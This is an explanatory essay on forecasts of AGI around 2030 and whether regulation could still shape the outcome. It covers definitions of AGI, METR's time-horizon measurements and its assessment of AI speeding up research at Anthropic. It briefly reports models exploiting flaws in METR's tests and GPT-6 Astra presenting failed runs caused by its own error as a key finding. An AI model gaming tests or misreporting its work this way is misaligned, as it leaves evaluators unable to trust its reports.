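# AGI Around 2030 and Whether Regulation Would Still Matter

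## The question and the terms it turns on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive, called timelines, differ by decades. Some researchers and company heads expect it by about 2030, many specialists expect it nearer the middle of the century, and the president of one leading company believes it is already here. Laws usually take years to make, and people who expect AGI by about 2030 disagree sharply about whether regulation could still affect how it turns out.

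An exchange under Alberto Romero's essay *GPT-4*, subtitled *The Bitterer Lesson*, already contains most of the dispute. Romero published the essay in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, a week after OpenAI launched its model GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, as he noted in *GPT-4 in 10 Keys* (2023). He started from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that in the long run raw computation does more for AI than human knowledge does. He predicted that AI systems would grow too complex for anyone to understand, leaving people as spectators. He added that none of this required AI to become smarter than people, which he was not sure was possible.

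In the comments on The Algorithmic Bridge, a reader wrote that it was far too late to slow AI down and that any government control would be partial at best. Romero disagreed. He thought there was still time for "adequate regulation" to address misinformation, bias, security and the concentration of power, among other concerns, with existential risk last on his list. The reader replied that perhaps they differed over the "event horizon". The reader assumed that AGI would emerge by 2030, and therefore concluded that efforts to regulate AI were "just tinkering on the edges".

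That diagnosis is about half right. Romero told another commenter that he did not expect AI to be more intelligent than people for a long time, so he and the reader did disagree about the date. But the reader's opening comment gave no date for AGI. The reader argued that controlling AI would take a world government, and that the chance to set one up had passed soon after 1945. Someone who believes that should think regulation is hopeless even if AGI won't arrive until 2080. If Romero had accepted the 2030 date, most of their disagreement would have remained.

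They were arguing about both when AGI will arrive, which is a question about technology, and what a given date implies for law, which is a question about institutions. Getting from "AGI by 2030" to "regulation is useless" takes further premises. One is that any rule worth having takes longer to make than the time that remains. Another is that a rule which arrives late, or covers only part of the problem, is worth very little. Either premise could be true or false whether AGI is four or forty years away.

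Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, expects AGI at almost exactly the same time as the reader, but he thinks its nearness makes regulation urgent, not pointless as the reader concluded. Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* gives his estimate as 2030, give or take a year. In July 2026, Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body to test the most capable models before release, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted it running before the end of the year.

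### Two meanings of "event horizon"

"Event horizon" is a term from physics for the boundary around a black hole that nothing can return from once inside. In the reader's comment, it means the date by which someone expects AGI. Other people use it for the moment after which nobody can steer events, more plainly called the point of no return.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the term in a sense closer to its meaning in physics when he said the world was already "past the event horizon". He meant a threshold already crossed, so his remark can't be read as a forecast date. Liu disputed his claim in *Have we crossed the AI event horizon?*.

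Different measures can have different points of no return, which may come years before AGI or after it. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be inside open-source models, which anyone can download, beyond the control of any government. If he is right, a rule meant to keep those capabilities out of public hands would stop working around the start of 2028, whatever happens with AGI, but a rule about who pays for the damage would still work after that.

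### How the definition of AGI moves the date

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." "Most" is a much easier standard to meet than "nearly all", and Brockman was less precise still. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the briefing. Siegler himself thought AGI had become a marketing term.

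An arrival date for AGI is useful to lawmakers only if they also have some account of what the system can do. If Brockman is right, AGI arrived before any of the AI laws still in draft could pass. Yet those laws could still achieve on September 4 whatever they could have achieved on September 2.

Some people put the date earlier still. Two weeks after the Astra launch, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* described the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who, together with Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models could barely write a sentence but were general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. If generality is all that counts, AGI is several years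 old. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, has a stricter standard for generality. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn and reason much better than people do from far less. A model could do every job in the economy and still fail this standard, because it concerns how a machine acquires its abilities.

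Hassabis's definition is strict in another way. His essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, and in an interview with Big Technology he stressed the "all". Proving a famous conjecture would not be enough, because the best human mathematicians also come up with the conjectures. In physics, he said, the system would have to be able to produce a new theory on the order of general relativity, as Einstein did. He rejected turning AGI into a marketing term.

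The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and people with strong forecasting records, works with something closer to a job specification. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- The system must beat the professional at the 90th percentile, judged by how people performed in 2025.
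- It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- It must manage this in every occupation that is primarily non-physical, across all sectors.
- It must be commercially available, and running it must cost no more than five times what the equivalent human labor costs.

Because of the word "every" in that list, a system that outclasses nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers is still not AGI if it cannot also outclass nearly all diplomats. The conditions on price and availability also matter, especially for regulation. A model that a company keeps for its own use is not AGI by this test, however capable it is, and neither is one that costs six times as much as the people it could replace. A government worried about theft of a dangerous model, or about what its owner might do with it, would want to act before the model was on sale at a reasonable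 price. LEAP asked panelists to forecast the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may well be later than the year AGI first exists.

The forecast dates cannot be read off a ranking of these definitions from loose to strict. A cheap and dependable system that could do every office job at the 90th percentile would meet LEAP's definition but not Hassabis's, since a physicist at the 90th percentile falls short of Einstein. Hassabis's definition might instead be met by a machine that invented new physics but was far too expensive to meet LEAP's. Hassabis also sets the higher bar for genius, yet he expects AGI roughly twenty years before LEAP's median expert does. The definitions alone cannot explain that gap, so Hassabis and the panel must also disagree about how fast AI will improve, or how soon it will become cheap and reliable across the whole economy.

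Comparing the same forecaster's predictions for different milestones shows the effect of a definition more clearly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) make this comparison possible in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, whereas LEAP's comparison is with the 90th percentile. They separately forecast the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder is mid-2028.

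A related milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Both tests depend on what a company would give up if it had to choose, which avoids arguments about what intelligence is. But no company actually faces the choice, so outsiders have to guess the answer from whatever the company lets them see.

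Forecasters watch both milestones, though neither requires any skill at medicine, teaching or law, because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the next AI systems, which then do so faster. If that process takes hold, change could come much faster after an automated coder than before it, and a legislature that had planned around a date for AGI would see the pace change while it was still drafting. Someone worried mainly about the speed of development therefore has more reason to watch the coder and the researcher than AGI, while someone worried about mass unemployment has more reason to watch LEAP's definition, which includes occupations and a price limit. Whether the law will be ready in time has a different answer for each of them, even if they agree on what AI will do and when.

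### What counts as regulation

Regulation, in this dispute, means rules and orders that a public authority can enforce: statutes, agency rules, executive orders, court action, and treaties. Companies' own commitments are not regulation, even when companies keep them. OpenAI, for example, sets risk thresholds for its models in a document called its preparedness framework. Fried reported that the company slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" threshold. The framework does constrain OpenAI, but the company wrote it and can rewrite it. Romero's reader, who wanted the AI sector to control AI, was asking for such commitments in place of regulation.

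These instruments differ widely in lead time, the time from starting work on a rule to the day it binds anyone. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze the most powerful models of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, overnight. Axios reported that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules or protocol to follow. Regulation is therefore not always slow, since governments can act very fast with powers they already hold. But the result may be improvised, which is why Hassabis called this episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

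Many cases fall near the line between regulation and commitment. The US government's review of new models before release is voluntary, and Europe has no pre-release check, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). A company that submits to a voluntary review is keeping a commitment, even if government scientists run the tests. But companies may volunteer under pressure. After Anthropic's models were frozen, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment.

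Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would at first voluntarily share their models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become mandatory for deployment in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if it judged one necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for binding rules, with an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models. Both men want their own companies to be subject to federal oversight, and they differ mainly over who should hold the authority.

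Views on what a short timeline means for regulation fall into three camps. Some people agree with Romero's reader that regulation will come too late to matter. Others think that if AGI is close, governments should pass laws to slow the development of the most capable AI. Still others think that ordinary regulation, the kind that already governs products, companies and professions, remains the right tool for AI.

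## The case that AGI arrives by about 2030

People who think regulation will come too late and people who want laws to slow AI down tend to agree that AGI is close. The strongest case for that has three parts. First, the methods that have improved AI so far should keep working for at least another two years. Second, if the best-known trend in AI ability continues, models could eventually do projects that take a person a year. Third, there is evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which would make the trend steeper.

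### Four drivers of progress

Benjamin Todd set out the argument about methods in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he wrote for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. He attributes recent progress to four drivers and expects all of them to continue until at least 2028.

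Pretraining gives a model its basic knowledge. Developers feed internet text into a neural network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and have it predict missing pieces of the text. After each prediction, the training software changes the parameters so that the next one should be more accurate. Companies have increased the computation used in training more than fourfold a year, while researchers have learned to get about three times as much out of the same computation each year. These gains multiply, so what Todd calls effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. Over five years, it grows by a factor of roughly 300,000, which is the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. Todd expects that companies could make another jump of that size by around 2028, at a cost of about $10 billion for one model.

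Developers use reinforcement learning to teach the pretrained model to reason. They give it a problem with a checkable answer, such as a math puzzle, and have it write out its reasoning. If the answer is right, they adjust the model to reason more like that. Before 2023 this didn't seem to work, because models reached right answers too rarely for there to be much to reinforce. Then in 2024 OpenAI used this method to make o1, which scored 70% on a set of science questions written for people with doctorates in the field, where GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. Correct solutions can also be used to train the next model, which eases the shortage of human text.

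Todd underestimated this driver. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had mastered it by September 2026. But part of that speed came from reinforcement learning's low starting point. It used a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024, so companies could expand it much faster than their total budgets. It now uses the majority, so they can't repeat that expansion.

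A model can give better answers by thinking for longer, without any change to the model itself. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for the equivalent of about a minute before it drifted off course, and that o1, which OpenAI made from GPT-4o, could do so for about an hour. The models that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics wrote more than 100 billion tokens (fragments of words). A person thinking at 300 tokens a minute, Todd's figure for human speed, would need over 600 years without a break to produce that many. Companies can then train a new model to immediately give the answers that an older one reached slowly, and have the new model think for longer too.

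Agent software turns a model that answers questions into one that carries out projects. It gives the model a memory and tools, and feeds back the result of each action so that the model can revise its plan. Small gains in reliability at each step greatly improve the odds of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 12% of the time, but at 99% per step, it will do so about 82% of the time. That may be why agents seemed disappointing at the end of 2025 and extremely useful to many programmers a few months later.

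Todd expects at least one new driver by 2030, since researchers have found one every year or two. He singles out the years around 2030 because the inputs can't keep growing at this rate for much longer. AI chips already take up about half of the world's most advanced chip production. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. Todd thinks the computation available for AI, which now triples every year, might then grow by about 50% a year. Electricity and the supply of human researchers would also become limits. So either AI becomes good enough by 2028–2032 to pay for its own improvement and do much of that work, or progress slows.

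This is a reason to expect AGI either soon or much later, rather than specifically by 2030. Todd gives a roughly 40% chance to AI having transformative effects in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

The drivers also show only that companies will put more into AI, so Todd needs to estimate what that will produce, and one measure he uses is revenue. The leading AI companies take in about $100 billion a year, and the figure has more than tripled each year. Four more years of that growth would bring it to around $10 trillion, which Todd thinks only something close to AGI could earn. He acknowledges that this threshold is a guess to the nearest factor of ten. The recent growth rate is also unstable. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start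 of an AI acceleration?* put the year's growth at an annualized eightfold, but by the end of September his figure was 5.5-fold.

### Extrapolating the task time horizon

Todd's other measure is the task time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

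1. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of its tasks. For the others it relies on estimates.
2. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and checks the successful runs for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% horizon, and the point where it crosses 80% is its 80% horizon.

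A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every four. METR currently estimates the recent doubling time at 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The acceleration extends beyond METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and traced it to reasoning models.

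In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long, which is about 9.3 doublings away. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach a work-year in mid-2029. At the older pace of one every seven months, it would get there in late 2031. METR's confidence interval for the recent pace gives dates from January 2029 to May 2030.

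The projected date depends far more on how fast the horizon doubles than on where it starts. METR probably overstates how long its tasks take people, because its contractors come to each task without background, like new hires, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker. If its times are twice as long as they should be, the true horizon is an hour and a half, and reaching a work-year would take one extra doubling, which adds only four months. Even an eightfold error would add only a year.

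Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious, because they change the slope of the trend. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate because the model had exploited a flaw in the test. METR also has few very long tasks, and more often has to estimate how long people would need for them. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, described the effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The model had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May the best model's 50% horizon had passed 16 hours, beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. The 80% horizon is still within the range that METR can measure, which is a good reason to extrapolate from it.

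The pace itself could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, which put recent growth at about tenfold a year, predicted a return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing costs. Todd's figures suggest that reinforcement learning has now reached that share. The doublings could instead come faster, because a model that can do month-long tasks may already have most of the skills that year-long tasks require.

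In November 2026, METR extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on work that required judgment.

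Reaching a work-year horizon would not amount to AGI. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a model that fails one in five of them is still some way from dependable. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. It is unclear what horizon would amount to even an automated coder, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* whether any finite horizon would. The extrapolation is better evidence that AI companies will soon have very capable AI programmers and research assistants. Getting from there to AGI depends on how much those assistants contribute to AI research.

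### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August 12, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

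METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. The public evidence for it comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

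The figure fell to 1.4 times with models from all developers included. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's older models may understate how good they were, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. Alternatively, METR said, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so comparing across companies would hide some of the acceleration.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up in AI progress, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It called this figure substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

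Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers go faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on the redacted evidence, but not what the evidence was. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

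Accepting the estimate therefore means trusting METR's judgment, and METR has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed very low risk, though METR agreed with the conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Still, an honest evaluator can misread ambiguous data, and nobody outside the two organizations can tell whether METR did.

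The public data allow a less dramatic explanation for the doubling of Anthropic's rate of improvement in late 2025, which is that the company perhaps benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In November 2026 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist pointed out, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024. Their rate of improvement on the Epoch index roughly doubled when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed about constant. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because agents were not yet good enough.

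This would explain the scores, and it fits METR's view that AI wasn't the only cause in late 2025, but it can't explain whatever is in the redacted evidence. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic got a one-time boost from reasoning training, its progress should continue at the new pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the pace should keep rising through 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public will have trouble telling which is happening, because the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

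### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published a second measurement, the pretraining loss of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

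Companies usually need exponentially more effective compute to bring the loss down in a straight line. By that rule, OpenAI would have had to increase its effective compute as much in one year as it previously had in seven. A change that large seems likely to have a one-time cause, and a LessWrong user proposed one in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, with far more computing power than before. This would produce the same kink in the line without any help from AI, and the user called it the null hypothesis to beat.

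According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a jump in ability to match the faster fall in loss. On December 5, METR researchers suggested, as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measures can diverge because pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science and programming. Kaplan still considers the loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI's figures are therefore good evidence that its base models have improved, but weak evidence about who or what caused the improvement.

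### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, AI must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. (She did not take part in the assessment, and gives the argument as her own opinion.)

Progress comes from more training computation and better algorithms. If both normally contribute equally and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Computation then contributes one unit and algorithms three, for a total of four instead of two. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

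Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, with the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of each. Without more computing power, a company would need four times the labor to double the rate of discovery and nine times the labor to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore arrives at a speed-up of about tenfold today, which she describes as researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

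A tenfold speed-up is close to the roughly twelvefold one that Anthropic's staff informally report for the company's internal models. But the calculation can also count against METR's estimate, because the speed-up would have to be larger if experiments matter more than Cotra assumes. If labor counts for a third and computing power for two-thirds, tripling the rate of discovery would take 27 times the labor. Anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration.

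Cotra extrapolates that if the speed-up compounds through recursive self-improvement, it would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive and her figure for the speed-up very uncertain. Even so, she considers METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

### From a speed-up to a date

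The AI Futures Project had built a forecast on this kind of speed-up before METR's report came out. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues presented a simple model of when the automated coder would arrive. It uses what they call coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1x means no help, so they track the excess over 1x and assume it grows exponentially.

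Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs were a present uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1x. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff put it at 4x in an April 2026 survey, while an experiment by METR found only 1.04x to 1.2x. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the experiment probably gave too low a figure because many developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and those were likely to be the people it helped most. In a separate survey by METR (2026), participants thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast, but METR saw reasons to suspect they were exaggerating.

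Output is also hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that, on standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies an uplift of more than 2x for research as a whole, though some of his colleagues disagree.

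As with the time horizon, the starting level matters less than one might expect. With Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04x for present uplift and his other inputs unchanged, the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2030. The doubling time matters more. If the excess over 1x took ten months to double instead of five, a present uplift of 2x would also lead to early 2030, and the lower bound would lead to late 2033 or early 2034. Kokotajlo bases his five months mainly on the staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The surveys alone imply a doubling every two months, but he chose a slower rate because Claude Mythos Preview may have been unusually strong and other researchers' estimates are slower. If staff exaggerated to the same degree throughout, the estimated doubling time would change little, but if they grew more enthusiastic, uplift would seem to rise faster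 than it did and the estimate would be too short.

The group then concluded from METR's assessment that its model had underestimated the speed of AI progress. In their November 10 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AGI, by their top-expert standard, will arrive before 2028.

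They reached the 2027 date by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research taste, their skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
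| Apply Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | 2027 |
| Run the full AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several draw on reports by Anthropic and its staff about their own work, and the authors name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their forecast. The February date calls for particular caution. The authors ran their model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. Few runs met that condition, and most of those that did used aggressive assumptions, which almost guarantee an early date. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later.

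The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned of possible modeling errors but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. They also suspect that the self-reports are too optimistic. They tried to work out why their earlier model had been wrong but reached no firm answer, so it is unclear whether the model needs new inputs or a different structure. The February date assumes that new inputs are enough.

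### From automated research to general AI

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, explained in an essay why he expects superintelligence by 2030, even though a superhuman AI researcher could still be bad at law, medicine or office management. He answered critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Patel had spent much of the previous year and a half arguing that today's models lack basic learning abilities, and he still thinks they are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job.

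Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, is something AI can master early, because researchers can check their progress against clear measures. These include pretraining loss, how fast a model learns a video game it has never seen, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. Better learning methods also tend to work well beyond the problem they were invented for. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. Patel therefore thinks that AI that is narrowly good at AI research could make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the resulting systems would be general in the way people are.

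Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and that this takes data someone has to produce. Patel replied with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic examples. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so an AI with their skills could take it over.

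The study covers only pretraining, however. Reinforcement learning also requires realistic tasks and a way to tell good work from bad, and Todd counts better training environments among the main sources of recent progress. An automated researcher may be able to build such environments for law or management without much help. But if it needs lawyers and managers to show it what good work looks like, and months or years to see how their decisions turn out, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and AGI could still take several more years.

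## The case that AGI takes longer

Ege Erdil works at Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, but Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, ten years later than Hassabis expects AGI. Part of the gap comes from the different milestones, since full automation presumably includes physical work and most definitions of AGI don't. The rest comes from a disagreement about whether AI research can accelerate rapidly on its own.

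In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil told Daniel Kokotajlo that they differ mainly over the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems find ever more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Better AI finds further improvements, and the loop runs long enough before it fizzles out that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, because he doesn't think the evidence justifies more. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

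If the loop never starts, further progress will depend, as it has so far, on more chips, electricity and data. Todd expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030, so someone who shares Erdil's doubts should expect progress to slow at about the time other people expect AGI. Erdil still thinks that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he thinks a great deal will remain to be done after that.

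Kokotajlo replies that automated researchers will soon supply whatever today's models lack. He considers it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" afterwards. When AGI arrives therefore depends heavily on how close AI is to doing whole jobs, particularly that of an AI researcher.

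### What a job takes besides its tasks

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

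The models did better at coding and data analysis than at anything that called for judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A careful junior researcher might make the first mistake, but would probably wonder about a result like that before writing it up. Newer models haven't solved the problem. When Epoch repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others, none of them met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

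Mowshowitz (2026) similarly found, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems yet struggled to work out what the user wanted. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described the general pattern in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A new model comes out, people declare that this one is AGI, and after a month or so of use it starts to feel dumb. Work then stalls wherever the model has poor judgment or can't check itself. Schulman couldn't predict how many more times the cycle would repeat.

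Poor judgment does more damage on long projects, because an early mistake can waste all the work that follows. Theo Browne, an early tester of GPT-6.2 Astra, tests models by having them rewrite the programming language TypeScript in another language, Rust. He had already spent more than $300,000 on tokens for the project. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that the new model's test ran for seven days without progress (*OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用*, 2026). One tester's project is weak evidence about agents in general, but a benchmark of shorter tasks would miss this kind of failure.

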